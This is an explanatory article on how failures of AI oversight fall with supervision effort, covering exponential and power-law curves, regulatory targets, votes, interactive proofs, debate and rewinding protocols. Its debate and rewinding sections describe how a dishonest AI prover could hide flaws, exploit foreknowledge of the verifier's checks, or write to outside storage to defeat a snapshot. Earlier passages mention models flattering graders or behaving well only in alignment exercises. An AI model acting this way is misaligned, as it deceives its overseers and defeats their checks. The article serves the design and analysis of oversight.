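# How residual failure rates of AI oversight fall as supervision effort increases

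## The question and how the possible curves differ

AI oversight is the examination of an AI system's work by people, other AI systems or both, to catch errors before they cause harm. Overseers miss some errors, but they can usually miss fewer by working harder, for example by looking twice, bringing in a second reviewer or running a larger model as the monitor. How quickly the missed share shrinks as effort grows is an open question. It could shrink exponentially, with each further check removing the same fraction of what remains. It could follow a power law, with each doubling of effort removing the same fraction. Or it could fall for a while and then stop at a level that more work of the same kind cannot lower. These possibilities look much alike over the first few checks, but at the very low failure rates that regulators ask of aircraft and reactors, the effort required differs by factors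 of thousands or millions.

### What an overseer does

An overseer is a person, an AI model or a combination of the two that judges another AI system's outputs or actions. A check is one examination by an overseer, and it may or may not reveal an error.

Some oversight happens during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or grade a model's answers, and training then shifts the model towards the answers they preferred. An error that the graders miss at this stage is worse than a single mistake, because training rewards it. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* describes a fundamental limitation of this method, which is that it assumes people can accurately evaluate what the system is doing. People already find it hard to spot every flaw in a large codebase, and a model may learn to tell its graders what they want to hear.

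Other oversight happens in deployment, when the system is doing real work. Code review is an example from the discussion of *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on how to think about the effort of checking AI. Someone asks an AI agent to add a feature to a codebase. The agent writes code, tests it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and submits the change for approval. The overseer has to judge how good the change is and whether it does active harm, such as opening a security hole. The overseer may read the whole record of the agent's steps, and may want to inspect suspicious code before the agent runs it.

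That last possibility matters because reviewing finished outputs misses some errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents in general during execution, because developers cannot list and test every sequence of actions in advance and some actions are irreversible. Many operators already supervise agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which Pan and colleagues found that 68% ran at most ten steps before an intervention and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

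Supervision effort is what the overseer's side puts in, measured in checks, computing power, human time, labelled examples or the share of work that people review. Each curve needs a stated unit because changing the unit can change the curve's shape. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a case in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. Yet to reach the same 76% reliability target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its work, about a third more than the second, which needed 29.6%. A plausible explanation is that reviewers had more trouble telling which of the first system's outputs needed attention, though the two percentages alone do not establish this.

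The essay on quantitative oversight focuses on this kind of spending. In its central case, people could fully understand any single action if they spent long enough on it, but the system takes so many actions that each one gets little time. Other discussions of scalable oversight (techniques for judging AI systems that may be very smart and knowledgeable) tend to picture an action so subtle that no human could ever understand it. The essay's aim is to get better judgements from a given amount of human time. Oversight is limited by money and also by delay, since an agent does nothing useful while it waits for approval of a risky step.

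### What counts as a failure

An overseer can miss an error in the system's work or raise a false alarm by objecting to work that was fine. An overseer who rejects everything misses nothing, so a low miss rate means little without knowing how many false alarms came with it. If a single objection is enough to block the work, adding checks lets fewer errors through but also stops more good work.

How much harm false alarms do depends on what happens after them. *ReplayRCA* (2026), an experiment in which AI supervisors watched AI agents work, counts false alarms separately from the damage that supervisors prevented. GPT-6 Luna, the supervisor most prone to false alarms, raised them in 8 of the 25 runs that succeeded. They did little harm because the agent usually finished its task anyway. In a hospital or a power grid, where a specialist might have to respond to each alarm, the same rate could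 make the supervisor useless.

The residual failure rate is the share of errors that remain undetected after all checks. (Theorists who design formal verification protocols use a stricter relative of it, the soundness error, which is the greatest probability that a false claim passes.) It is easy to confuse the residual failure rate with the rate of harmful outcomes, which also depends on how often the system errs:

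harmful outcomes per task = error frequency × share missed

If a system makes a harmful error in 2% of its tasks and the overseer misses 10% of those errors, one task in 500 has a harmful error that goes uncaught. Total harm is this rate multiplied by the number of tasks, so it can grow even while oversight improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which AI tools triple the number of applications that reach a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

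### Three curves

Write n for supervision effort and R(n) for the residual failure rate. Exponential decline has the form

R(n) = e0 · exp(−cn)

where e0 is the rate at zero effort and c measures how much each unit of effort achieves. Each added unit multiplies the rate by the same factor, exp(−c). If every check halves the residue, c is about 0.69. Independent checks produce this curve when every error is equally easy to catch. Checks are independent if, given a particular error, one check's missing it does not make another's missing it more likely.

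Power-law decline has the form

R(n) = a · n^(−b)

where a is the rate at one unit of effort and b sets the steepness. Each doubling of effort multiplies the rate by 2^(−b), which is one half when b = 1 and about 0.71 when b = 0.5. A mixture of easy and hard errors can produce this curve if it has a heavy tail, meaning enough errors with a very low chance of detection per check that they dominate what remains after many checks.

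A floor is a residual failure rate that more effort of the same kind cannot lower. It adds a constant f to either formula:

R(n) = f + e0 · exp(−cn)  or  R(n) = f + a · n^(−b)

The usual suspect behind a floor is a common cause, a shared weakness that makes several checks miss the same error.

Suppose one check leaves 10% of errors undetected and the goal is 0.001%, a ten-thousandfold cut. If each extra check halves the share left undetected, reaching the goal takes 14 more checks. Under a power law, it takes 10,000 times the original effort with b = 1 and 100 million times with b = 0.5. The values in this table are calculated from the formulas, with every curve starting at 10%.

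| Number of checks | Exponential, halving per check | Power law, b = 1 | Power law, b = 0.5 | Exponential with a floor of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 7.1% | 5.05% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 5% | 1.34% |
| 8 | 0.08% | 1.25% | 3.5% | 0.18% |
| 15 | 0.0006% | 0.67% | 2.6% | 0.10% |
| Needed for 0.001% | 15 | 10,000 | 100 million | no number is enough |

If each check takes a reviewer ten minutes, the exponential case requires two and a half hours per item. The power law requires roughly one working year per item with b = 1, and about nine thousand working years with b = 0.5.

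The upper rows of the table show that the curves are hard to tell apart after only a few checks. After two checks, the exponential and the steeper power law give exactly the same failure rate. After four, the exponential gives 1.34% with a floor and 1.25% without one. Someone who planted 1,000 known errors and counted the misses would expect about 13 in either case, and could not tell from the count whether the floor existed. The difference becomes large only where misses are rare, and measuring rare misses requires very large samples.

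Nobody appears to have asked explicitly whether the failures of AI oversight fall exponentially or as a power law. The essay on quantitative oversight comes close when it calls for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, especially in tasks like auditing code for backdoors. Engineers have discussed the same choice for reliability in general, which they measure in "nines" (99% is two nines, 99.9% is three). Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla for five years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that every further nine takes "a constant amount of work". Since each nine cuts failures tenfold, this means that failures fall exponentially with effort. Kevin Kelly repeats Karpathy's rule as workplace folklore in The Technium's *The March of Nines*, but adds that some technologists think each nine takes ten times as much effort as the last,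 which would make the curve a power law with b = 1.

Both men were talking about building a reliable product, which involves redesign as well as inspection, so neither rule is evidence about oversight. Kelly also thinks nobody reaches the next nine by doing more of the same; they have to reorganise the work or invent something. That fits neither smooth curve and sounds more like a series of floors, where the failure rate stops falling until someone introduces a new method.

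### How much more effort a stronger system needs

The shape of the curve matters most if the tolerable failure rate keeps falling, and there is reason to expect it will. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, argued in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. A reader asked what scale the vertical axes of his graphs used, pointing out that a linear axis would imply that additive progress in alignment can keep up with multiplicative growth in capability. Barak replied that he had been deliberately vague, and that some kind of logarithmic axis might make sense, because when capability rises tenfold, one wants to cut the probability of error by some factor, which he did not specify.

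The consequence for effort takes a few lines of algebra. The derivation is not Barak's and comes from no published source; it only combines his remark with the formulas above. Let capability grow by a factor K, and let the tolerable residual failure rate fall as 1/K, so that a tenfold rise in capability calls for a tenfold cut. Call the rate tolerated at the start r. Then R(n) must equal r/K, and solving for n gives

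exponential decline: n = (1/c) · [ln K + ln(e0/r)]

power-law decline: n = (a/r)^(1/b) · K^(1/b)

Required effort grows as the logarithm of K if the residual failure rate falls exponentially with effort, and as K^(1/b) if it falls as a power law. For a thousandfold rise in capability, an overseer whose checks each halve the residual rate needs ten more checks. An overseer on a power law needs 1,000 times the effort if b = 1 and a million times if b = 0.5. If the failure rate has a floor, no amount of effort is enough once K exceeds some value.

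These results depend heavily on the assumption of 1/K. If a tenfold rise in capability only calls for halving the failure rate, a thousandfold rise calls for an eightfold cut, and the three answers shrink to three more checks, 8 times the effort and 64 times the effort. The power law then requires much more effort, but not a hopeless amount. The derivation also treats b and c as constants, though they may well get worse as the capability gap (how much stronger the overseen system is than its overseer) widens.

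A system that performs more tasks requires more oversight effort, even if it becomes no more capable. If it performs ten times as many tasks with the same error frequency, its overseers must miss a tenth as large a share of the errors to keep total harm constant. Under a power law with b = 1, that requires ten times the effort on each task, or a hundred times the effort overall. Under exponential decline, where each check halves the share of errors missed, it requires three or four more checks on each of ten times as many tasks.

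### Targets from aviation and nuclear power

How low should the failure rate of oversight be? *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) observes that guarantees about schemes in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones have mostly been qualitative, while other dangerous technologies have numerical limits. Its example is the limit for civil aircraft, a fatality rate below 10^−5 per flight hour.

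The regulator's own guidance gives a much smaller number for a narrower event. *AC 25.1309-1B*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular on the safety of aircraft systems, calls for each catastrophic failure condition to have an average probability on the order of 10^−9 per flight hour or less. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that such a strict limit can come from dividing a rate of less than one accident in ten million hours, for all systems together, by an assumed total of about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

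NRC (1997), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper, records a staff proposal to use frequencies of 10^−4 per reactor-year for core damage and 10^−5 for a large early release of radioactivity.

These are all rates of harm over time, so converting them into a share of missed errors requires knowing how often errors occur. If an AI agent makes one catastrophic error every thousand hours, its overseers can miss at most one in a million of those errors to meet 10^−9 per hour. Reaching that level from a 10% miss rate takes 17 more checks if each one halves the miss rate, or 100,000 times the effort if the miss rate follows a power law with b = 1.

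Neither regulator treats meeting its numerical target as enough. A design that meets the FAA's figures supplies "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and it treats a set of failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent. Multiplying together the miss rates of several similar AI monitors would violate that rule, because it assumes that they fail independently. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* reports that the advisers who proposed a fuel-melt limit of 10^−4 per reactor-year in 1980 thought it would be difficult to demonstrate a much lower rate with very high confidence, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. They therefore set a separate limit on releases after a melt. Very low miss rates are also hard to demonstrate in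 AI oversight. To show with 95% confidence that overseers miss fewer than 0.001% of errors, a tester would have to plant about 300,000 errors and see every one caught.

### Safety methods that improve with compute

A common response to growing stakes is to choose safety methods that scale with AI systems. One of OpenAI's principles in *How we think about safety and alignment* is to seek methods that become more effective as models become more capable. Barak asks for ways to "productively scale up compute" for honesty, monitoring and following intent.

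*High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk Noam Brown gave on Stephen McAleer's behalf, makes the argument in more detail, and Brown said where he disagreed. Developers now put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, which makes agents more capable and, McAleer thinks, harder to align. He argues that a little alignment training at the end is not enough, because the model may learn to distinguish the alignment exercises from real work and behave well only in the exercises. He would also spend large amounts of compute on the overseer. One model searches for behaviour that fools a grader, the grader learns from each success, and the hardened grader then supervises the agent both in training and in use. Brown cautioned that the procedure needs cases where someone knows the true answer, and that the grader may be robust only on cases of that sort.

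The argument gives a good reason to prefer methods that can use more compute, but it doesn't establish how quickly they improve. Under a power law with b = 0.1, more compute still helps, but halving the missed errors takes about a thousand times as much. OpenAI's principle is also about improvement with model capability rather than supervision effort. A method may work better with more capable models but improve little when an overseer puts more effort into it.

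Time is the most misleading axis of all. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* describes an exponential increase in the computation used to train AI systems, and Patel remarked in his interview with Karpathy that the current build-out would multiply the world's available compute tenfold in a year or two. Suppose oversight compute grows exponentially too, as n = n0 · exp(gt), where t is time and g the growth rate. Put that into the power law and the result is

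R = a · n0^(−b) · exp(−bgt)

which is exponential decline in t. With compute growing tenfold a year and b = 0.5, missed errors fall by a factor of about 3.2 every year. A chart by year would show a steady march of nines, although each year's improvement cost ten times as much compute as the last, and progress would stop in the year that the spending stopped growing. To tell the curves apart one has to plot failures against effort. With failures on a logarithmic axis, exponential decline is a straight line when the effort axis is linear, a power law is a straight line when the effort axis is logarithmic too, and a floor flattens out on both.

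## Why independent checks could cut failures exponentially

Suppose an AI agent has left a flaw in some code, and each check of that code misses the flaw with probability q. If the checks are independent, two of them both miss it with probability q × q, and n of them all miss it with probability

R(n) = q^n = exp(−n · ln(1/q))

which is exponential decline with c = ln(1/q). If a check misses one flaw in ten, every repetition adds a nine, and six checks leave one flaw in a million. Even a poor check gets there eventually. If it misses nine flaws in ten, 132 repetitions bring the residual failure rate below one in a million, and another 132 bring it below one in a trillion.

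Failure rates can fall exponentially even when checks aren't fully independent. The probability that n checks all miss an error is the product of each check's chance of missing it given that all the earlier checks did. If each of these chances is at most some q below 1, the product is at most q^n. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) rely on bounds of this kind in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their model, an LLM with unlimited computing power defends a claim, and a person questions it and sometimes gets a check wrong. They prove a limit on the chance that the person ever accepts a false claim, even if the LLM adapts each answer to the conversation so far.

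In their examples, the bound on each check comes from randomness. An organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has conflicts picks one of its J requirements at random and compares it with the records. If there is a conflict, this check finds it with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the LLM has been. But 1/J can be so small that checking every requirement is better, even though the chance of missing a conflict falls exponentially with more random checks. With 100 requirements and one conflict, the organiser needs 459 random checks to push the chance of missing it below 1%, while checking all 100 once would find it for certain.

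Some tasks allow much more powerful checks. Suppose an AI model outputs C as the product of two large matrices A and B. Freivalds' test, which Zhang and colleagues also discuss, picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, even in a single entry, the test detects the error with probability at least one half. Twenty such tests have less than one chance in a million of missing the error. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, they take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for redoing the work in the ordinary way.

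False alarms compound in the same way. If good work passes each check with probability s, and a single objection blocks it, it survives n checks with probability s^n. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask which review lengths limit both the acceptance of false claims and the rejection of true ones. Suppose q is 10%, and the overseer wants to pass at most one flaw in a million and at least 90% of good work. If s is 99%, any length from six to ten checks meets both targets. If s is 95%, no length does, because the first target requires at least six checks and the second allows at most two. When a person with a fixed amount of attention does more checks, each one gets less effort, so q may rise.

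### Majority votes

Voting deals with misses and false alarms together. Let N reviewers judge the same piece of work independently, each being right with probability 1/2 + g, and let the majority decide. Score each reviewer 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The expected average score is 1/2 + g, and the majority can be wrong only if the actual average is 1/2 or less, a shortfall of at least g. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the probability of such a shortfall:

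P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2g²N)

For reviewers who are right two times in three, g is 1/6 and the bound becomes exp(−N/18). Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves this version for repeated runs of a randomised checker. The table gives the number of reviewers needed under this bound.

| Each reviewer is right | Reviewers for 1% error | Reviewers for one error in a million |
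|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 922 | 2,764 |
| 60% | 231 | 691 |
| two times in three | 83 | 249 |
| 90% | 15 | 44 |

The bound somewhat overstates the number of votes needed. For the 1% target with reviewers who are right two times in three, an exact calculation gives fewer than 50. But weaker reviewers do require many more votes, since halving g quadruples the number.

Voting also takes more reviewers than letting any single objection block the work. If each reviewer misses a third of flaws, the chance that 13 reviewers all miss a given flaw is less than one in a million, while a vote requires 249 reviewers to reach that rate. But if each reviewer also objects to a third of good work, only about one good item in 200 gets past all 13. A vote needs more reviewers because it limits both missed flaws and wrongly blocked work.

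Failures fall exponentially only if g is positive for the item in question. If reviewers are right only 40% of the time about a particular flaw, the same inequality works in reverse, and a majority of 249 gets it wrong more than 99% of the time. This is true even if their average accuracy across many items is two in three. Lu similarly points out that an automated checker that confidently accepts a false answer gives very consistent verdicts, so repeating the check only confirms the mistake.

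### Checking one answer again or looking for an answer that passes

Both derivations concern repeated checks of one fixed answer. Developers often have a model generate new answers until one passes the check. Lu classes this similar-looking procedure as search and warns that the majority bound doesn't cover it.

The difference matters most when the model cannot solve the task, so that every answer it generates is wrong. If the check passes a wrong answer with probability q, the chance that at least one of k wrong answers passes is

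1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 1%, a false answer has a 1% chance of passing the check on a single attempt, but a 63% chance of passing at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Here, more checking raises the chance that a false answer gets through.

Repeated checks can offset the added risk of searching through many candidates if the overseer knows how many were tried. If each of k candidates gets n independent checks, and each check passes a bad candidate with probability q, the chance of a false acceptance is at most k · q^n. With q = 10%, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates therefore requires one extra check per candidate to keep the same bound.

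Search does no such harm if the checker never passes a false answer. Lu ran an experiment in which a program-repair agent proposed small logical programs and a checker tested each one on every possible input. For programs with eight inputs and full editing permissions, trying candidates blindly took an average of 1,094 calls to the checker. An agent that used the checker's counterexamples to skip candidates that would fail needed 10.42 calls and found the same correct programs. The better search didn't change which answers could pass. With a fallible checker, a more efficient search could instead be quicker to find wrong answers that pass.

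### Interactive proofs

In the schedule and matrix examples, randomness limits what a dishonest system can achieve. Computer scientists have developed that idea since the 1980s in the theory of interactive proofs. An interactive proof is an exchange of messages between a prover, which is powerful but untrusted, and a verifier, which is much weaker but can make random choices. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The proof has to satisfy two requirements:

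- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier, with certainty in the strictest version.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover convinces the verifier with probability above a stated limit, the soundness error, whatever its strategy and however much computing power it has.

The soundness requirement covers every false claim, even the hardest to refute. A protocol with a soundness error of 10% catches each false claim at least 90% of the time, whereas an overseer with an average miss rate of 10% may still miss a few kinds of error almost every time. Soundness therefore provides a single q that holds for all errors, which the formula q^n requires.

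Repeating the protocol makes the chance of accepting a false claim fall exponentially. Suppose one run has a soundness error of 1/3. If the verifier repeats the protocol with fresh random choices and accepts only if every run accepts, a false claim survives R runs with probability at most 3^−R. To get below 2^−40, about one in a trillion, R must be at least 40/log2(3), which is 25.2, so 26 runs are enough. The verifier still accepts every true claim, because an honest prover passes every run with certainty. This is the strongest form of the case for exponential decline, because the guarantee holds against a deliberate adversary and the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of nines of reliability.

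The classical results on interactive proofs leave a serious gap for AI oversight, because they apply to computations that someone can write out in full mathematical detail. Overseeing an AI system often involves steps that nobody can write out, such as a lawyer's judgement that a contract clause is acceptable. Theorists model such a step as an oracle, a function that the prover and verifier can query without seeing how it works. A proof relativises if it still works with any oracle attached. The most famous theorem in the field gives an interactive proof for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, but it doesn't relativise. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers a result relevant to AI safety only if it relativises.

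### Debate

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, avoids the obstacle by adding a second prover. Two AI models argue for opposing claims in front of a weaker judge, who decides which is right.

An opponent helps because it can tell the judge where to look. Suppose one model claims that all 500 clauses of a contract are acceptable. If clause 212 is bad, the opponent names it, and the judge reads one clause instead of 500. In a longer argument, the opponent picks the part it disputes, the first model breaks that part into smaller ones, and they repeat this until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to settle. If every part breaks into ten, six stages lead from a claim with a million basic steps to a single step. "AI safety via debate" shows that an ideal debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same large class covered by the theorem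 IP = PSPACE. The debate result also relativises, meaning that it still holds when the debaters and the judge can all query the same black box.

Debate makes each check take so little effort that many judges can answer the last small question. Any one judge can still get it wrong, but if the judges err independently, the majority bound applies.

Debate assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. If both models miss clause 212 or choose to hide it, the judge's attention goes elsewhere. Chen and colleagues find this assumption worrying, along with the requirements that the models be equally capable and have the right incentives. Irving and his co-authors recognised in 2018 that debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Later work found that a dishonest debater may construct an argument whose flaw is very hard to locate.

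### Proofs without a truthful debater

Chen and colleagues go back to one prover, whom the verifier doesn't trust at all. With no opponent to point out the false step, the verifier has to find it by sampling. Sampling cannot work for every computation. If a single false answer among a million judgements would change the final output, the verifier would have to repeat all million to be sure. An earlier theorem by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan rules out efficient proofs that work for all computations with oracles.

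So Chen and colleagues consider only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To change the output, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers, and a random sample of the answers is likely to include a false one.

One of their protocols uses cryptography. The prover lists every question to the judge with its answer, and commits to the list with a short fingerprint that makes it infeasible to alter any entry later. It then proves that the listed answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier opens 2/ε randomly chosen entries and asks the real judge those questions. If more than a fraction ε of the entries are false, the sample misses all of them with probability at most 1/e², about 14%. Another protocol needs no cryptography, but its verifier's running time grows with the size of the computation.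 It reaches a soundness error of 2^−σ with a number of queries proportional to σ/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how many real tasks are robust. They consider robustness a natural assumption because human judgement is already error-prone, and an output that changes with one person's mistake wouldn't mean much. They also suggest using redundancy to make tasks robust, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

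Redundancy helps against scattered mistakes, but much less against a prover that can choose where to lie. Suppose a prover claims that all 1,000 clauses in a contract are acceptable when one is bad. If one person judges each clause, the prover has to falsify one answer in 1,000. If five people judge each clause and the majority decides, it has to falsify three answers in 5,000. That is a smaller share, so a random sample of the same size is less likely to include a false answer.

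Chen and colleagues also consider oracles that a low-degree polynomial can represent. The verifier then needs only one query, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. Anyone can convert a database into this form, but no comparable form is known for human judgement.

### Rewinding the prover

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the supervision effort needed for robust computations by rewinding the AI model between questions, which overseers can't do with a person. A verifier who controls the machine can save a snapshot of the model's state, ask a question, then restore the snapshot and ask another. The model has no memory of the first question. The paper calls a protocol that relies on this a rewindable interactive proof.

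Suppose the prover claims that a computation containing a million expert judgements gives the answer "yes". The prover first supplies a claimed answer to every judgement. What remains is ordinary logic, and existing techniques can prove that these answers lead to "yes". The prover encodes the record of the computation so that any two different records differ in a large share of their symbols. The verifier then has a good chance of exposing a faulty record by reading only a few symbols instead of the whole record.

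The claimed answers themselves may still be false. If "yes" is wrong and the computation is ε-robust, more than a fraction ε of them must be. The verifier picks m of the judgements at random and asks the real judge about each. A single random pick lands on a true answer with probability below 1 − ε, so

P(all m samples miss) ≤ (1 − ε)^m ≤ exp(−εm)

The chance of missing the falsehood is again q^n, with q = 1 − ε, so it doesn't depend on the size of the computation. With ε = 0.1, 139 samples bring that chance below one in a million, whether the computation contains a thousand judgements or a billion.

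The encoded record is too long to send, so the verifier has to ask the prover for individual symbols. A dishonest prover could then invent the record as it goes, choosing each symbol to fit the questions it has already heard. The verifier prevents this by rewinding the prover, before each question, to the moment when it had just fixed the record. Every reply then comes from the same state and can't depend on the other questions, so the replies must all match one fixed record. An older kind of proof gets a similar effect by questioning several provers separately. But the usual method with two provers compares only one randomly chosen answer, so its chance of catching a cheat shrinks as the number of questions grows, a loss that rewinding avoids.

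In the theoretical version of the protocol, one run uses about 1.8/ε samples and has a soundness error of at most 1/3, with half of that allowed for unlucky samples and half for the encoded record. The verifier then resets the prover to its starting state and repeats the protocol with new random choices. Because the prover keeps no memory between runs, 26 runs bring the soundness error below 2^−40. This guarantee doesn't depend on the prover being truthful, and it holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

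### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues implemented the protocol and measured the resources it used on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that guessed the digit from only six of an image's nonzero pixels. It was right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation ran the judge on many random views of one image and reported whether it guessed a given digit for most of them. The number of views ranged from 256 (2^8) to about 67 million (2^26). The researchers ran the protocol once, with enough samples to reach a soundness error of 2^−40, instead of repeating it 26 times.

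The table shows median costs, with times as multiples of the time it took to evaluate the whole computation directly.

| Views in the computation | Verifier's queries to the judge | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 76 | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 2^16 | 76 | 46× | 117× |
| 2^22 | 76 | 1.17× | 61× |
| 2^24 | 78 | 0.39× | 59× |
| 2^26 | 80 | 0.12× | 59× |

The verifier consulted the judge a median of about 76 times, and this number hardly changed as the computation grew by a factor of 260,000. The sampling formula gives about the same number at every size because the median ε stayed at about 0.31. Each sample therefore missed with probability at most about 0.69, and it takes about 76 samples to bring the chance that all of them miss down to 2^−41, the share of the error that the researchers allowed for sampling.

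Running time was less impressive. The verifier became faster than direct evaluation only at about seven million views, and the prover took around 60 times as long as direct evaluation at the larger sizes. However, this comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage because the researchers had computed the judge's answers in advance, so each query took a fraction of a nanosecond. With a person or a large model as the judge, queries would take up most of the running time, and the verifier would become faster than direct evaluation at a far smaller size.

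The experiment tested how much effort the protocol takes and provides no new evidence about how often it fails. The figure of 2^−40 comes from the proof. The verifier accepted all of the roughly 500 runs with an honest prover, but those runs could not have confirmed the figure. The researchers also picked 50 images whose smallest computations were already robust to at least one wrong answer in eight. They point out that a verifier could estimate a simple majority like this one without a prover, by sampling about as many views. The protocol becomes necessary when a computation processes the judgements further or uses some answers to choose later questions, and these computations did neither.

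### What the exponential rate depends on

The protocols need a correct judge because they treat the judge's answers as the definition of what is right. Zhang and colleagues observe this about the formal work on both debate and single-prover proofs. If an expert consistently misreads one type of clause, the verifier can become almost certain of an answer that contains the misreading. A robust protocol can tolerate some of these mistakes, provided they are a small enough share of the judge's answers. More samples don't help with the rest, because those mistakes have a common cause. The verifier also needs a description of the computation that connects the judgements to the output, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify work that nobody knows how to describe.

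The output must also remain sound when a few judgements are wrong. The number of samples grows as 1/ε, so the method suits questions such as whether most documents in a large set meet a standard. Searching a codebase for a single backdoor is much more like the conference schedule. If one false answer among 10,000 can hide the backdoor, reducing the chance of missing it to below 1% takes about 46,000 random samples, more than four times the work of checking every answer once.

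The verifier must choose its checks at random, and the prover must commit to its answers before it learns those choices. A prover that knows which 76 judgements the verifier will examine can answer those truthfully and falsify others. The soundness error applies to each attempt, so retries give a false claim more chances to pass. At an error of 2^−40, a billion attempts give it up to about a one in a thousand chance. Guan and colleagues note that in the compact proofs common in blockchains, a prover can retry in private until it gets random challenges that a false proof can pass, so designers aim for a far smaller error, typically on the order of 2^−128. With a rewindable prover, the verifier sees every attempt, so 2^−40 may be enough.

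Lastly, rewinding has to erase everything the prover could have learned. The guarantee fails if a cheating prover can reach storage outside the snapshot. For example, an agent that can write to a file on another server could record the verifier's first question, read the file after being restored, and fit its next reply to that question. The snapshot also has to include the model's source of random numbers, or the same state could produce different replies. These conditions are easier to meet for a model sealed in a virtual machine than for an agent with internet access and its own notes. The protocol also restores the prover before every question, which for a real model means copying its state each time, and Guan and colleagues don't count this work.

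## Why unequal difficulty can turn the decline into a power law

The formula q^n gives the chance that n checks all miss one error. The residual failure rate is an average over many errors, and some are much easier to spot than others. Nearly every reader of a program will notice a misspelled function name, but only one reader in a thousand might notice a flaw that matters only when two processes finish in an unusual order. When errors differ this much, the average can fall as a power law even though the chance of missing each error falls exponentially.

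Let p be the chance that one check detects a given error, and suppose that checks are independent and that one detection is enough. The error survives k checks with probability (1 − p)^k, so the residual failure rate is

R(k) = E[(1 − p)^k]

where E stands for the average over all errors. If p is 0.5 for every error, ten checks leave 0.5^10 of them, or about 0.1%. Now suppose instead that p takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. The average p is still 0.5, so the first check still catches half the errors. But averaging (1 − p)^k over that range gives

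R(k) = 1/(k + 1)

and ten checks leave one error in 11, or about 9%. Getting down to 0.1% takes 999 checks.

The early checks remove mostly easy errors, so the ones that remain are harder on average, and an equally capable overseer finds a smaller share of them with each check. In the uniform case, the next check finds a share 1/(k + 2) of the errors that have survived k checks. The first check finds half of the errors, the 11th finds one in 12 of those left, and the 101st finds one in 102.

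For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to exp(−kp). The chance that an error escapes 1,000 checks is 0.004% if p = 1%, 37% if p = 0.1%, and 90% if p = 0.01%. So the errors left after k checks are roughly those with p below 1/k, and the shape of the curve depends on how many errors have p close to zero.

### The condition for a power law

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove two theorems that make this rule of thumb precise. They wanted to explain why a language model's failure rate across many tasks falls as a power law in the number of attempts per task, even though the chance of failing any single task should fall exponentially. Below, "check" replaces their "attempt" and "caught" replaces their "solved".

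Suppose that the density of p near zero is close to C · p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. Replacing (1 − p)^k by exp(−kp) and substituting u = kp gives

∫ C p^(b−1) exp(−kp) dp = C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) exp(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is fixed. Errors with larger p drop out of the result because they survive many checks with exponentially small probability. The first theorem therefore says that a density of this form produces power-law decline with exponent b. The second theorem is the converse. If the residue falls as A · k^(−b), the density near zero must behave like (A/Γ(b)) · p^(b−1). This direction needs mild conditions: the density must be continuous near zero, without wild oscillations, and no lump of errors may have p exactly zero, since such errors produce a floor.

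The Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for probabilities, makes the result concrete. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), and for large k

R(k) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

For any β, the exponent is α, which controls the density near zero. The uniform distribution is the case α = β = 1.

In every row of the table below, the average p is 0.5. The values come from the formulas.

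| How p varies between errors | Left after 1 check | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 for all errors | 50% | 0.1% | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| Uniform between 0.1 and 0.9 | 50% | 3.6% | 0.00003% | effectively 0 |
| Beta, α = β = 2 | 50% | 3.8% | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Beta, α = β = 0.5 | 50% | 17.6% | 5.6% | 1.8% |

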